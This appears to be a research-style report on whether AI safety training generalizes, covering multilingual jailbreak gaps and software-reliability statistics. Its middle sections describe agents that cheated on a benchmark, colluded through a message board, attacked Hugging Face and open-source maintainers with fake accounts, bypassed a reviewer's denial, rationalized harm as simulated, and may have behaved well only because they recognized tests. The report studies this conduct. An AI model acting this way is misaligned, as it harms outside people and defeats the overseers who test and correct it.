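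Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational because they didn't intervene on the models' internal states. The models also split Amharic words into many small fragments, which may distort the measurements for reasons unrelated to safety. Still, Mistral gave at least one fluent, harmful answer in Swahili, so not every failure came from misunderstanding the language.

### Safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer

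The two steps are easier to see in reasoning models, whose written thinking is often in English even when the request isn't. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who developed the ACTR training method, measured how often a model reasoned safely and then answered unsafely. On MultiJail, Qwen3 8B did this for under 0.4% of requests in English and 6.7% in Nepali. On another test set, the rates were zero in English and 14.0% in Nepali.

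The researchers also replaced the model's reasoning about each request with the reasoning it had written for the English version. If worse reasoning had caused the failures, this should have prevented many of them. But Qwen's average attack success rate in six other languages only fell from 16.09% to 16.03%, and Gemma 4 12B's from 8.41% to 7.99%. The researchers suggest that the models use their reasoning less when answering in these languages. Measurements of how much the answers depend on the reasoning generally fit this explanation, though not perfectly across languages.

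The disconnect doesn't explain every failure. Qwen failed on 27.6% of the Nepali requests in MultiJail, and only about a quarter of those failures followed reasoning that the judge considered safe. For Gemma in Bengali, the share was 60%. It is odd that better reasoning didn't help with the rest of Qwen's failures, unless its English reasoning was often unsafe too.

ACTR's success in unseen languages is some of the best evidence that closing a gap can strengthen a connection the model already has, because the training rewarded answers only for agreeing with the reasoning, without indicating which requests were harmful.

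### Reward models in low-resource languages

Most safety training also depends on the reward model recognizing harm. If it doesn't reliably score good answers above bad ones in some language, reinforcement learning gets no useful signal in that language.

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that this is the main obstacle. They report that reward models pick the better of two answers only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages, no better than guessing. They acknowledge that the figure comes mainly from one older study and needs replication.

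In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model based on Llama 2 on translated examples. Its accuracy was 63.3% in five high-resource languages and 49.4% in five low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Kamba. Reinforcement learning with this reward model cut harmful answers from 77.4% to 66.0% in the high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 78.0% in the low-resource ones. The training data was balanced across languages, so Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to the scarcity of low-resource languages in the pretraining data. But the reward model was weak even in English and French, and a better one might have done better in Hausa too.

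Newer reward models do much better, at least in languages with more text. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that grade answers, four of them reward models, in 23 languages. Many chose the better answer more than 90% of the time. The languages included Hindi, Hebrew and Ukrainian, which have far more text online than Kamba, so these results don't overturn the older result for languages with the least text.

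Zhou and colleagues found a different fault, which pairwise accuracy doesn't reveal. The models gave the same answer higher scores in lower-resource languages. With a single cutoff for all languages, one reward model accepted 23% of answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. As with the shifted harm scores that Aziz and colleagues found, the ranking is mostly right but the threshold is wrong. The shift should matter less in reinforcement learning that compares answers in the same language, where it largely cancels out, than in filters that block anything below a fixed score.

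### Shortcuts in refusal training

Refusal training may teach a model to rely on superficial cues. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* investigates this with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had no safety training. The researchers trained it to give short, direct refusals to harmful requests, using 800 examples in one version and 5,000 in another, along with ordinary helpful answers. Training on 800 examples was enough for plain harmful requests, but the models did much worse on four unfamiliar kinds of attack, including requests written in a cipher or in the past tense.

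The researchers then sampled up to 128 answers to each prompt and kept the best. This reduced attack success by 60% on average, and brought it below 10% for the cipher. They conclude that the model had the necessary safety knowledge from pretraining, but that refusal training had not made it use that knowledge consistently.

With this many samples, however, the test is easy to pass. If the best answer is the safest one, a model that refuses only 2% of the time, independently on each try, would pass about 92% of the time, because that is its chance of refusing at least once in 128 tries (1 − 0.98¹²⁸ ≈ 0.92). The result therefore shows that the model can produce a suitable refusal, but not that it nearly always recognizes the request as harmful.

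The paper explains the failures with a standard result about learning under distribution shift:

error on new inputs ≤ error on training inputs + distance between the two + a constant.

The distance here is between the model's internal states for the two kinds of input, so it depends on what the model has learned as well as on the text. After ordinary refusal training, the internal states for plain harmful requests were easy to tell from those for harmless requests, but the states for unfamiliar attacks overlapped with the harmless ones. Two methods that train on internal states, including a form of latent adversarial training, kept the attacks separate from the harmless requests. The researchers argue that a short refusal is so easy to learn that the model can rely on any cue that distinguishes the harmful requests in its training data from the harmless ones.

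To fix this, the researchers trained the model to reason about safety before it answers. Early versions sometimes judged a request correctly but still failed to refuse it, much as Qwen did in Nepali, so the researchers added an instruction to base the final answer on that judgment.

### What a shared mechanism predicts for an unforeseen input

Suppose someone invents a way of asking that no developer has considered. If refusals come from a shared mechanism, the model would refuse whenever the request produced a strong enough harm signal inside it, even though no training example looked like it. If they come from a collection of separate rules, the model would refuse only if the request happened to trigger one of them.

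Suppose a model recognizes that a request is harmful with probability q, and refuses with probability a when it does. If it understands the request and never refuses for any other reason, it gives a harmful answer with probability 1 − qa. When q and a are both 99%, that happens about 2% of the time. If an unfamiliar input lowers q to 60%, it happens about 41% of the time, and raising a to 100% would reduce that only to 40%.

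Known gaps seem to involve both recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. When o1-preview answered requests phrased in the past tense, it had often noted that they might be harmful, so recognition wasn't the main problem there. Recognition may well be the problem with language games, which the model has to decode first, but none of these studies examined what happens inside the model when it processes them.

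*Minionese* (2026), a benchmark in 18 languages, found different patterns of failure even among changes to a prompt's language: ordinary translation, mixing languages, writing a language in another script, and imitating the stilted style of translated text. The effect of changing the script depended on the script, while mixing languages still worked in the lowest-resource group. A developer who strengthened recognition in one of these forms would still have to check the others.

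Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, because outsiders can't read the internal states of the leading closed ones. Larger models can process more languages and codes, so they may recognize harm in more of them. Their developers could test this by measuring the harm signal on a new kind of input before any further training, comparing harmful requests with harmless ones that closely resemble them. A strong signal followed by a harmful answer would point to a faulty connection between the signal and refusal, which a few training examples might repair. If there were no signal, the model would first have to learn to recognize the harm.

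## Agents in situations their developers had not tested

A model can refuse a harmful request in Swahili if it recognizes it, but an agent can cause harm without ever receiving a harmful request. For example, an agent asked to repair a program might delete a colleague's files or break into a stranger's server because that looks like the quickest way to finish. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, called this "a shift in the risk landscape". According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), AISI warned that harm can come from agents exceeding their authority as well as from people misusing them.

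Acting well takes many decisions, while refusing takes only one, about a piece of text. The right action often depends on facts outside the text. For example, a routine command can be a crime when run on someone else's server. Refusing the whole task is also seldom the right response to an obstacle, because an agent that gives up at every error message is as useless as a chatbot that refuses harmless questions. A good agent looks for another permitted route, asks someone, or reports that it couldn't finish.

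Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. An agent with a 0.1% chance of overstepping at each of 200 independent steps would overstep at least once in about 18% of runs. Real steps aren't independent, because an agent that has adopted a bad plan tends to keep following it. The failures are therefore probably concentrated in fewer but worse runs.

An agent's action also lacks the natural baseline that a language gap has, which is the same request in plain English. The closest substitute is to describe the action to the model, ask whether it would be acceptable, and compare the answer with what the model does. AISI made this comparison after an incident in its own tests.

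### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members wrote it with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the flaw didn't allow an attack.

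Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they noticed traces of other agents in the shared system they installed software from, and they started leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way in five days. Within hours, they had worked out how to compute any flag without solving the task.

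The agents believed, based on the benchmark's published description, that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they organized large projects to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, and METR thought they did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

Training a model to refuse requests for help with hacking would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something. The agents had picked the wrong target, and METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks.

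The failures also spread from one agent to another. Agents on the message board shared methods and assigned each other work, so the 700 participants' failures were far from independent. Testing one agent at a time could have missed this behavior. By contrast, if one copy of a model answers a harmful request in Zulu, that doesn't make the next copy more likely to do so.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research prototype that the company didn't intend to release. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that an internal OpenAI team had already seen some of this behavior in May, seven weeks before the break-in, when an agent used a message board during training. METR's investigators didn't cover those earlier events. They also had only six days on site and had to rely on AI agents, which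 were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months later, with new tests of whether the model respects limits. The table compares its failure rates with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | When OpenAI built the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target that was off limits | 55.4% | 0% | After the July incident |
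| Trying to get around a reviewer's denial | 5% | 0% | After Astra's training |
| Working around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% | After Astra's training |
| Following improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% | Drawing on the July incident |

For the planted targets, OpenAI hid a second flag in the test system surrounding some of the hardest ExploitGym problems. Reaching this flag took real effort but was easier than solving the assigned problem. Astra never attacked the planted targets, and it solved 1.3% of the assigned problems legitimately.

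The denial test used a feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a second model reviews risky commands. Each run began just after the reviewer had blocked a command. In nearly all of its failures, Sol tried a similar command, but in 0.3% of runs it exploited a weakness in the reviewer's setup. The warning test also began after the agent had met an obstacle, such as an access error. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI switched off the outside controls that might have stopped the agent.

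Because OpenAI built the denial and warning tests after training, it couldn't have trained Astra on them. It also says it didn't design any training tasks to match the planted-target test or reproduce the July incident. Training did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks, and the test was meant to check whether that training carried over. The results are therefore evidence that the repair extends beyond the examples used in training. But by then OpenAI knew that its agents might go around barriers, so the tests presented new cases of a shift it had anticipated, comparable to a thirteenth language.

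OpenAI cautions that zero observed attacks on the planted targets doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use. The test covers two planted services in unusually difficult hacking problems. A low but nonzero failure rate could also produce zero failures in a finite number of runs.

The models did fail in tests closer to everyday work. OpenAI put them in realistic office applications with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of runs, and Astra did in 3.4%. When the models had a written policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 8.0% for Sol and 3.0% for Astra. OpenAI trains Astra to follow this kind of policy, so the result with the policy is weaker evidence about generalization.

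OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, letting each model generate the next turn. An automated monitor checked for serious misbehavior, meaning behavior a reasonable user would strongly object to. It flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra found a service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages without asking. Astra was flagged less often than Sol overall, but more often for searching for credentials.

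The flag rate fell least on the replayed tasks, by 53%, compared with 70% for warnings and 100% for denials and planted targets. That could mean the training worked best in situations that most resembled a test of obedience. But if some of the flags were false alarms, which no training would remove, the true improvement was larger. At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a million such tasks would produce about 630 flags.

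### A test on which Astra did worse than Sol

AISI's test for the same system card used simulated hacking contests in which previous attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the results of everything the agent did, so it couldn't harm anyone. AISI tested whether the agent would leave the contest and try to plant malicious code in open-source software that the target might use (a supply-chain attack). OpenAI reports that Astra went out of scope in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500.

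AISI's own paper gives higher figures, measured after the researchers made the simulation more realistic. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* that Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Astra sometimes created fake identities, or submitted harmless contributions before the malicious one.

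The researchers also took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra out of scope and gave it instructions with one extra line: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The original instructions had already listed the permitted networks without including the internet, so the line only spelled out what they implied. It doesn't mention the internet or open-source software. A rule of this form can in principle forbid actions that its author never imagined, whereas a ban on internet access covers only the internet. Astra still attacked in 8% of the runs with the added line.

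In the same ten scenarios, Astra requested permission for a specific action in 82% of runs, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Nobody was there to answer, and the system always sent the same automatic message, telling Astra to proceed using its best judgment. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. OpenAI's training in when to seek approval may have carried over only in part, since Astra often asked for permission but did not reliably wait for a real answer.

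OpenAI's tests and AISI's rank Astra and Sol in opposite orders, although both include difficult hacking tasks with the usual cyber safeguards off. Perhaps Astra learned to leave test infrastructure alone but not strangers' software projects, in which case the repair would be narrower than OpenAI's results suggest. Astra is also more capable, which may matter because some agents failed to carry out an attack only because they couldn't create an account or ran out of time. Or Astra may have attacked more because it recognized the simulation as fake and thought nobody could be harmed, which AISI thinks may explain some of the attacks.

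### The Mythos 5 incident

AISI built its supply-chain test after an incident in its own work. From 25 to 28 July 2026, agents in two of its hacking challenges took unauthorized action on the live internet in 19 of 122 attempts, according to a technical report quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the cases involved the company's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst one, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real person's open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

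This is close to a real example of an unanticipated shift. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that the behavior was more extensive and severe than it had anticipated, and that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions against such actions. AISI had also misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, much like the impossible tasks in ExploitGym.

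In an earlier case, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to an outside system during a security test. Anthropic discovered this only in August, while preparing transcripts for METR, as it explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful failure rate, because an agent without internet access can't attack outside systems.

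In those four incidents, Anthropic's testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 had less justification for treating a real maintainer as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why it did so.

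The researchers returned to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their work so they can continue with less text in memory. The researchers edited this summary, inserting up to 16 facts that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

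With about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 facts. When the researchers added a section to the summary saying not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested also continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three Claude models, so its size depends partly on the question's wording.

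These results resemble the failures of Qwen3 8B in Nepali, where the model sometimes reasoned safely and then answered unsafely. In both cases the model could make the right judgment but didn't act on it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may have generalized better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They couldn't check this without knowing more about the training.

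The model's reasoning was also biased. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model they compared, and all of its invalid arguments favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project, though human programmers who use Claude often have such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial, although Anthropic had released the model that year. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task.

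To see how common the behavior was, they ran eight models in 100 simulated contests.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
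| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but the scores probably mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly didn't attack because an attack looked impractical, and a more capable model with the same disposition might have attacked. Its score therefore resembles GPT-3.5 Turbo's low failure rate in Base64, which GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't read. Opus 4.8's score of 8% is also uncertain, because the model ran out of memory before the end in 153 of 200 runs.

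The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better. On its face, this is another successful repair of a discovered fault.

### When a model recognizes a test

The improvement may be misleading, because the newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, its score is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or evaluation awareness explains the drop.

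The same problem affects Astra's results. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning contained mentions of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at high effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, partly because it had only three days for testing.

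Suppose a model recognizes a share w of test runs as tests and never misbehaves in those. If its measured failure rate is m, its failure rate in the runs it doesn't recognize is m / (1 − w). With m = 0.17% and w = 50.6%, this gives 0.34%, which is still very low, so the awareness that Astra expressed can't by itself explain its advantage over Sol. The worry is that Astra also recognized runs without expressing it. If it had recognized 99% of all runs, the same formula would give 17%.

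OpenAI compares results like these to results on tests that a model saw in training. A model can't have seen a test in training if the test was built afterward, but it can still recognize it as a test by its general style.

This objection applies less to the replayed coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had mentioned it, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The models could still have recognized an evaluation without mentioning it, but this result makes a purely artificial improvement less likely.

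Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse. In AISI's contests, Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol. Astra may have attacked because it believed nobody would be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat misbehavior in a simulation as important evidence, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated. Agents sometimes mistake ordinary work for a test too. In OpenAI's original coding traffic, which was real use, 0.76% of transcripts showed evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it believes the consequences are real could therefore cause harm if it mistakes a real situation for a simulation.

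Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that a severe fault affecting its models' behavior everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. For severe faults limited to certain contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. The report's stated limitations include that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent faults may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

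METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, though only as their best guess. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review but did neither. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, the conclusion will become less secure as models improve, even if their alignment does not get worse.

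### How much carries over from refusals in other languages

The language experiments do offer some encouragement, because models trained to refuse in 43 languages also refused in Basque. Safety training can therefore work on inputs that look nothing like its examples. Training on Kutasov and colleagues' chats about ethical dilemmas likewise made Claude less likely to use blackmail when acting as an agent. Its earlier chat data had not done this, so the content of the training seems to matter as well as its format.

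However, the Basque result works because translating a request doesn't change whether it is harmful, so a model can learn to ignore the language. Agents can't ignore small differences in their circumstances, because those can determine whether an action is harmful. The same commands may be fine against a contest server but not against the maintainer of a similar-looking project. Learning to recognize the meaning of a request regardless of its wording doesn't teach a model to find out whose server it is attacking.

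Training may also work against good conduct in agents more strongly than it worked against refusals in Zulu. In Wei and colleagues' terms, most language gaps are mismatched generalization, while the incidents of 2026 look more like competing objectives. Developers reward agents for finishing difficult tasks, and an agent that bypasses a barrier will sometimes finish when a more careful one would not. If the scorer doesn't detect this, training strengthens the behavior. When a developer adds examples in Zulu, no comparable pressure works against the repair. For agents, each new round of training on difficult tasks brings the pressure back, so a repair that worked for one model may not last in the next.

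This difference may also explain why so many of the failures came from impossible tasks. An agent that can solve its problem legitimately has little reason to look for another way, so a test made up of solvable tasks could miss the fault completely. Testers can therefore vary difficulty deliberately, even when they can't foresee which barrier an agent will try to get around.

In a proper held-out test for agents, researchers would train a model to respect some kinds of limit, such as access errors and a reviewer's denials, and test it on others, such as other people's property and messages from unknown agents. OpenAI's planted-target test comes fairly close, but only the company knows which related situations were in Astra's training. Outside researchers would need that information to run their own version, along with some impossible tasks and a setting realistic enough that the model seldom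 identifies it as a test. They would also need tasks in which the unusual route is permitted, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by stopping at every obstacle.

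## What found and fixed faults say about faults not yet found

Held-out tests are still the exception, and most of the record consists of gaps that someone found and a developer then closed. Software engineers have faced a similar problem for decades, since they know which bugs testers have found and fixed but not how often the program will still fail. Their statistical methods for estimating this apply to language models too, as long as the methods' assumptions hold.

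### Finding a gap and fixing it

A gap closes only after someone finds it, ideally before it does harm, and the developer fixes it. Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 gaps, testers find 60 of them in time, and the developer fixes 95% of those. That leaves 43 gaps open, only three of them because a repair failed. Fixing all 60 would still leave 40 open, while finding 80 gaps at the same repair rate would leave 24.

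The public record in this example would show 57 of 60 known gaps closed. It would look the same if the model had 600 gaps, with 543 still open. The closure rate therefore measures only the second step, repair.

Even the repair rate may not apply to unknown gaps. The known gaps are the ones somebody could describe and reproduce, and such gaps are probably easier to train against.

Another drawback of counting gaps is that it treats them all as equally important. Ten defects in an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) point out in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*. For most purposes, the chance that a user runs into an unknown gap matters more than the number of gaps.

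### How far a passed test should move the odds

Bayes' rule shows how little a retest of a closed gap helps to tell a general repair from a local patch:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | general repair) / P(result | local patch).

Suppose, using invented probabilities, that a patched gap passes a retest with probability 0.95 if the repair is general and 0.90 if it is a local patch. One pass multiplies the odds of a general repair by about 1.06, and five passes multiply them by about 1.3. After five passes, someone who started at even odds would be 57% confident that the repair was general.

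Suppose testers try a new family, which the model passes with probability 0.8 under a general repair and 0.2 under a local patch. A single pass multiplies the odds of a general repair by 4, which takes the same person from 50% to 80% confidence. It would take 26 retests to have the same effect.

Multiplying the ratios assumes the retests are independent given the reading. If a single round of training covered five languages, a model that passes in one will probably pass in the others, and five passes may provide hardly more evidence than one.

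Selective reporting can mislead readers more. Suppose a developer tests the model on three new families and it passes only one. The pass multiplies the odds by 4 and each failure divides them by 4, so together the results divide the odds by 4. A reader who hears only about the pass will multiply them by 4 instead.

Confidence that a repair is general is also different from confidence that the next new family will pass. If a new family has a 0.8 chance of passing after a general repair and a 0.2 chance otherwise, someone who is 80% sure the repair is general should put the chance of another pass at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. That figure holds only if the next family is like the ones used to estimate the two pass rates. Under an unanticipated shift, nobody knows either pass rate, so the calculation can't give a reliable estimate.

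### What a test without failures can establish

Suppose a model goes through 10,000 independent tests and never fails (again, an invented example). Its failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−np), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. For 10,000 tests, the upper limit on p is 0.03% at 95% confidence.

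In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations without complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for samples larger than 30. If the true failure rate were at a limit of 0.03%, a million similar requests a day would still produce 300 failures daily.

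The tests have to be independent. If the 10,000 prompts were 100 requests, each worded 100 ways, and all wordings of a request succeeded or failed together, the effective sample would be 100 and the limit would be 3%.

They also have to come from the same distribution as real use. Suppose 1% of use lies outside anything the tests sampled. The tests say nothing about that part, so in the worst case the model always fails there, and the limit becomes

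0.99 × 0.03% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.03%.

Running 10 million tests instead of 10,000 would only lower this figure to just over 1%. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty is about the untested part.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend the same cautious step for engineering models in general: estimate the probability that an assumption holds, and count the system as failing whenever the assumption is false. An engineer can often estimate that probability by testing components, and a developer can measure what share of requests arrive in languages it hasn't tested. But if no one has named a kind of input, the developer doesn't know what to look for in the traffic, so the 1% in the example would have to be a guess.

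An unchanged model's failure rate can also rise when it receives the same kinds of input in different proportions. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the engineering term "operational profile" for the mix of uses a system meets, and argues that any reliability figure depends on it. Suppose a model fails on 1% of requests in one low-resource language and 0.01% of all others. If that language grows from 0.1% to 10% of use, the overall failure rate rises about tenfold, from 0.011% to 0.109%. This shift is easy to correct for if someone has measured each language's failure rate separately.

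### Why very low failure rates are so hard to demonstrate

Littlewood and Strigini asked what evidence could show that software meets the extreme reliability requirements sometimes set for computers in aircraft, trains and power plants. The best-known requirement allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight.

Their calculation starts with an observer who has no prior opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of another t hours without one at

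t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To get even odds of surviving another billion hours, testers would need a billion hours of failure-free operation, which is about 114,000 years on one machine. For a model that has handled 10,000 conversations safely, the formula gives only a 1% chance that the next million will all be safe.

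An observer who already has good reasons for confidence can do better, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from testing. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing begins. For language models, the best basis for such a belief would probably be an understanding of how refusal works inside the model, but existing studies fall well short of the understanding needed.

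A developer's track record is another possible source. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we started with no opinion about it, the expected chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A hypothetical developer that had closed all of 12 known gaps would have a 13 in 14 chance, or 93%, of closing the next one. This calculation assumes that the repairs are independent and equally likely to succeed. Littlewood and Strigini think such an assumption is probably optimistic for software, because there is no convincing measure of how similar two products are. There is no such measure for families of input either, as the contrast between Basque and the altered language games showed.

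They also considered combining several kinds of evidence, such as a good track record and a long test without failures. They found that the combination justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. They suggested designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, however good it seemed, which in practice meant adding separate safety mechanisms.

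Separate mechanisms help less if they fail on the same inputs. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which different teams wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were hard for everyone. The filter in front of o1 had this problem, since it missed most of the past-tense requests that the model also tended to answer.

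### Software reliability growth

Unlike the methods so far, which use tests without failures, reliability growth models use the failures that testing finds. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the fault, run it again, and record the times between failures. If the times grow longer, the program is improving, and a curve fitted to them predicts how the improvement will continue.

The classic example is the Goel–Okumoto model. It assumes that the expected number of faults found by time t is

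m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)),

where a is the total number that testing will eventually find and b is the speed at which it finds them. Suppose testers find 30 kinds of jailbreak in the first month and 15 in the second (invented numbers). The rate is halving each month, so the curve levels off at 60, and the model predicts that 15 kinds remain.

Suppose the total number of faults found levels off, then jumps in the third month when a tester tries phrasing requests in the past tense or starts testing agents. The curve had flattened because the testers were running out of ideas, which looks the same in the data as a model running out of faults. Reliability growth models assume that future failures will come from the same process as past ones. An unanticipated shift breaks that assumption, even if the curve fits the past data perfectly.

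Littlewood and Strigini report that engineers can often make accurate predictions with growth models, and can check which of the competing models to trust, provided the goals are modest and the test cases represent real use. They also write that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns even when the environment stays the same. In data from a military-style command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. Reaching the later figure took nearly 12 times as much testing in total, for less than four times the reliability. Common faults show up early and rare ones late, so each repair removes less risk than the one before. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused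 an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

This is partly reassuring for language models. If the search for gaps resembles ordinary use, most of the remaining gaps are ones ordinary users seldom meet. But a fault that one copy would hit about once in 5,000 years would turn up about once a day across 1.8 million copies running at once, and an attacker who learns of it can trigger it at will.

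Most growth models also assume that fixes work. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much harm that fault could do. In some large systems with long histories of repair, another fix was as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Safety training carries a similar risk, as Casper and colleagues found with adversarial training.

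### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Statisticians can use a sample to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, without knowing how many kinds exist. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose a developer has 40 failure reports, sorted into kinds, and six of the kinds appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report will be of a new kind is 6/40, or 15%.

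Six of the 40 reports describe a kind of fault that appears in none of the other 39. A report picked at random therefore has a 15% chance of being new compared with the rest, and the next report should have about the same chance of describing a new kind.

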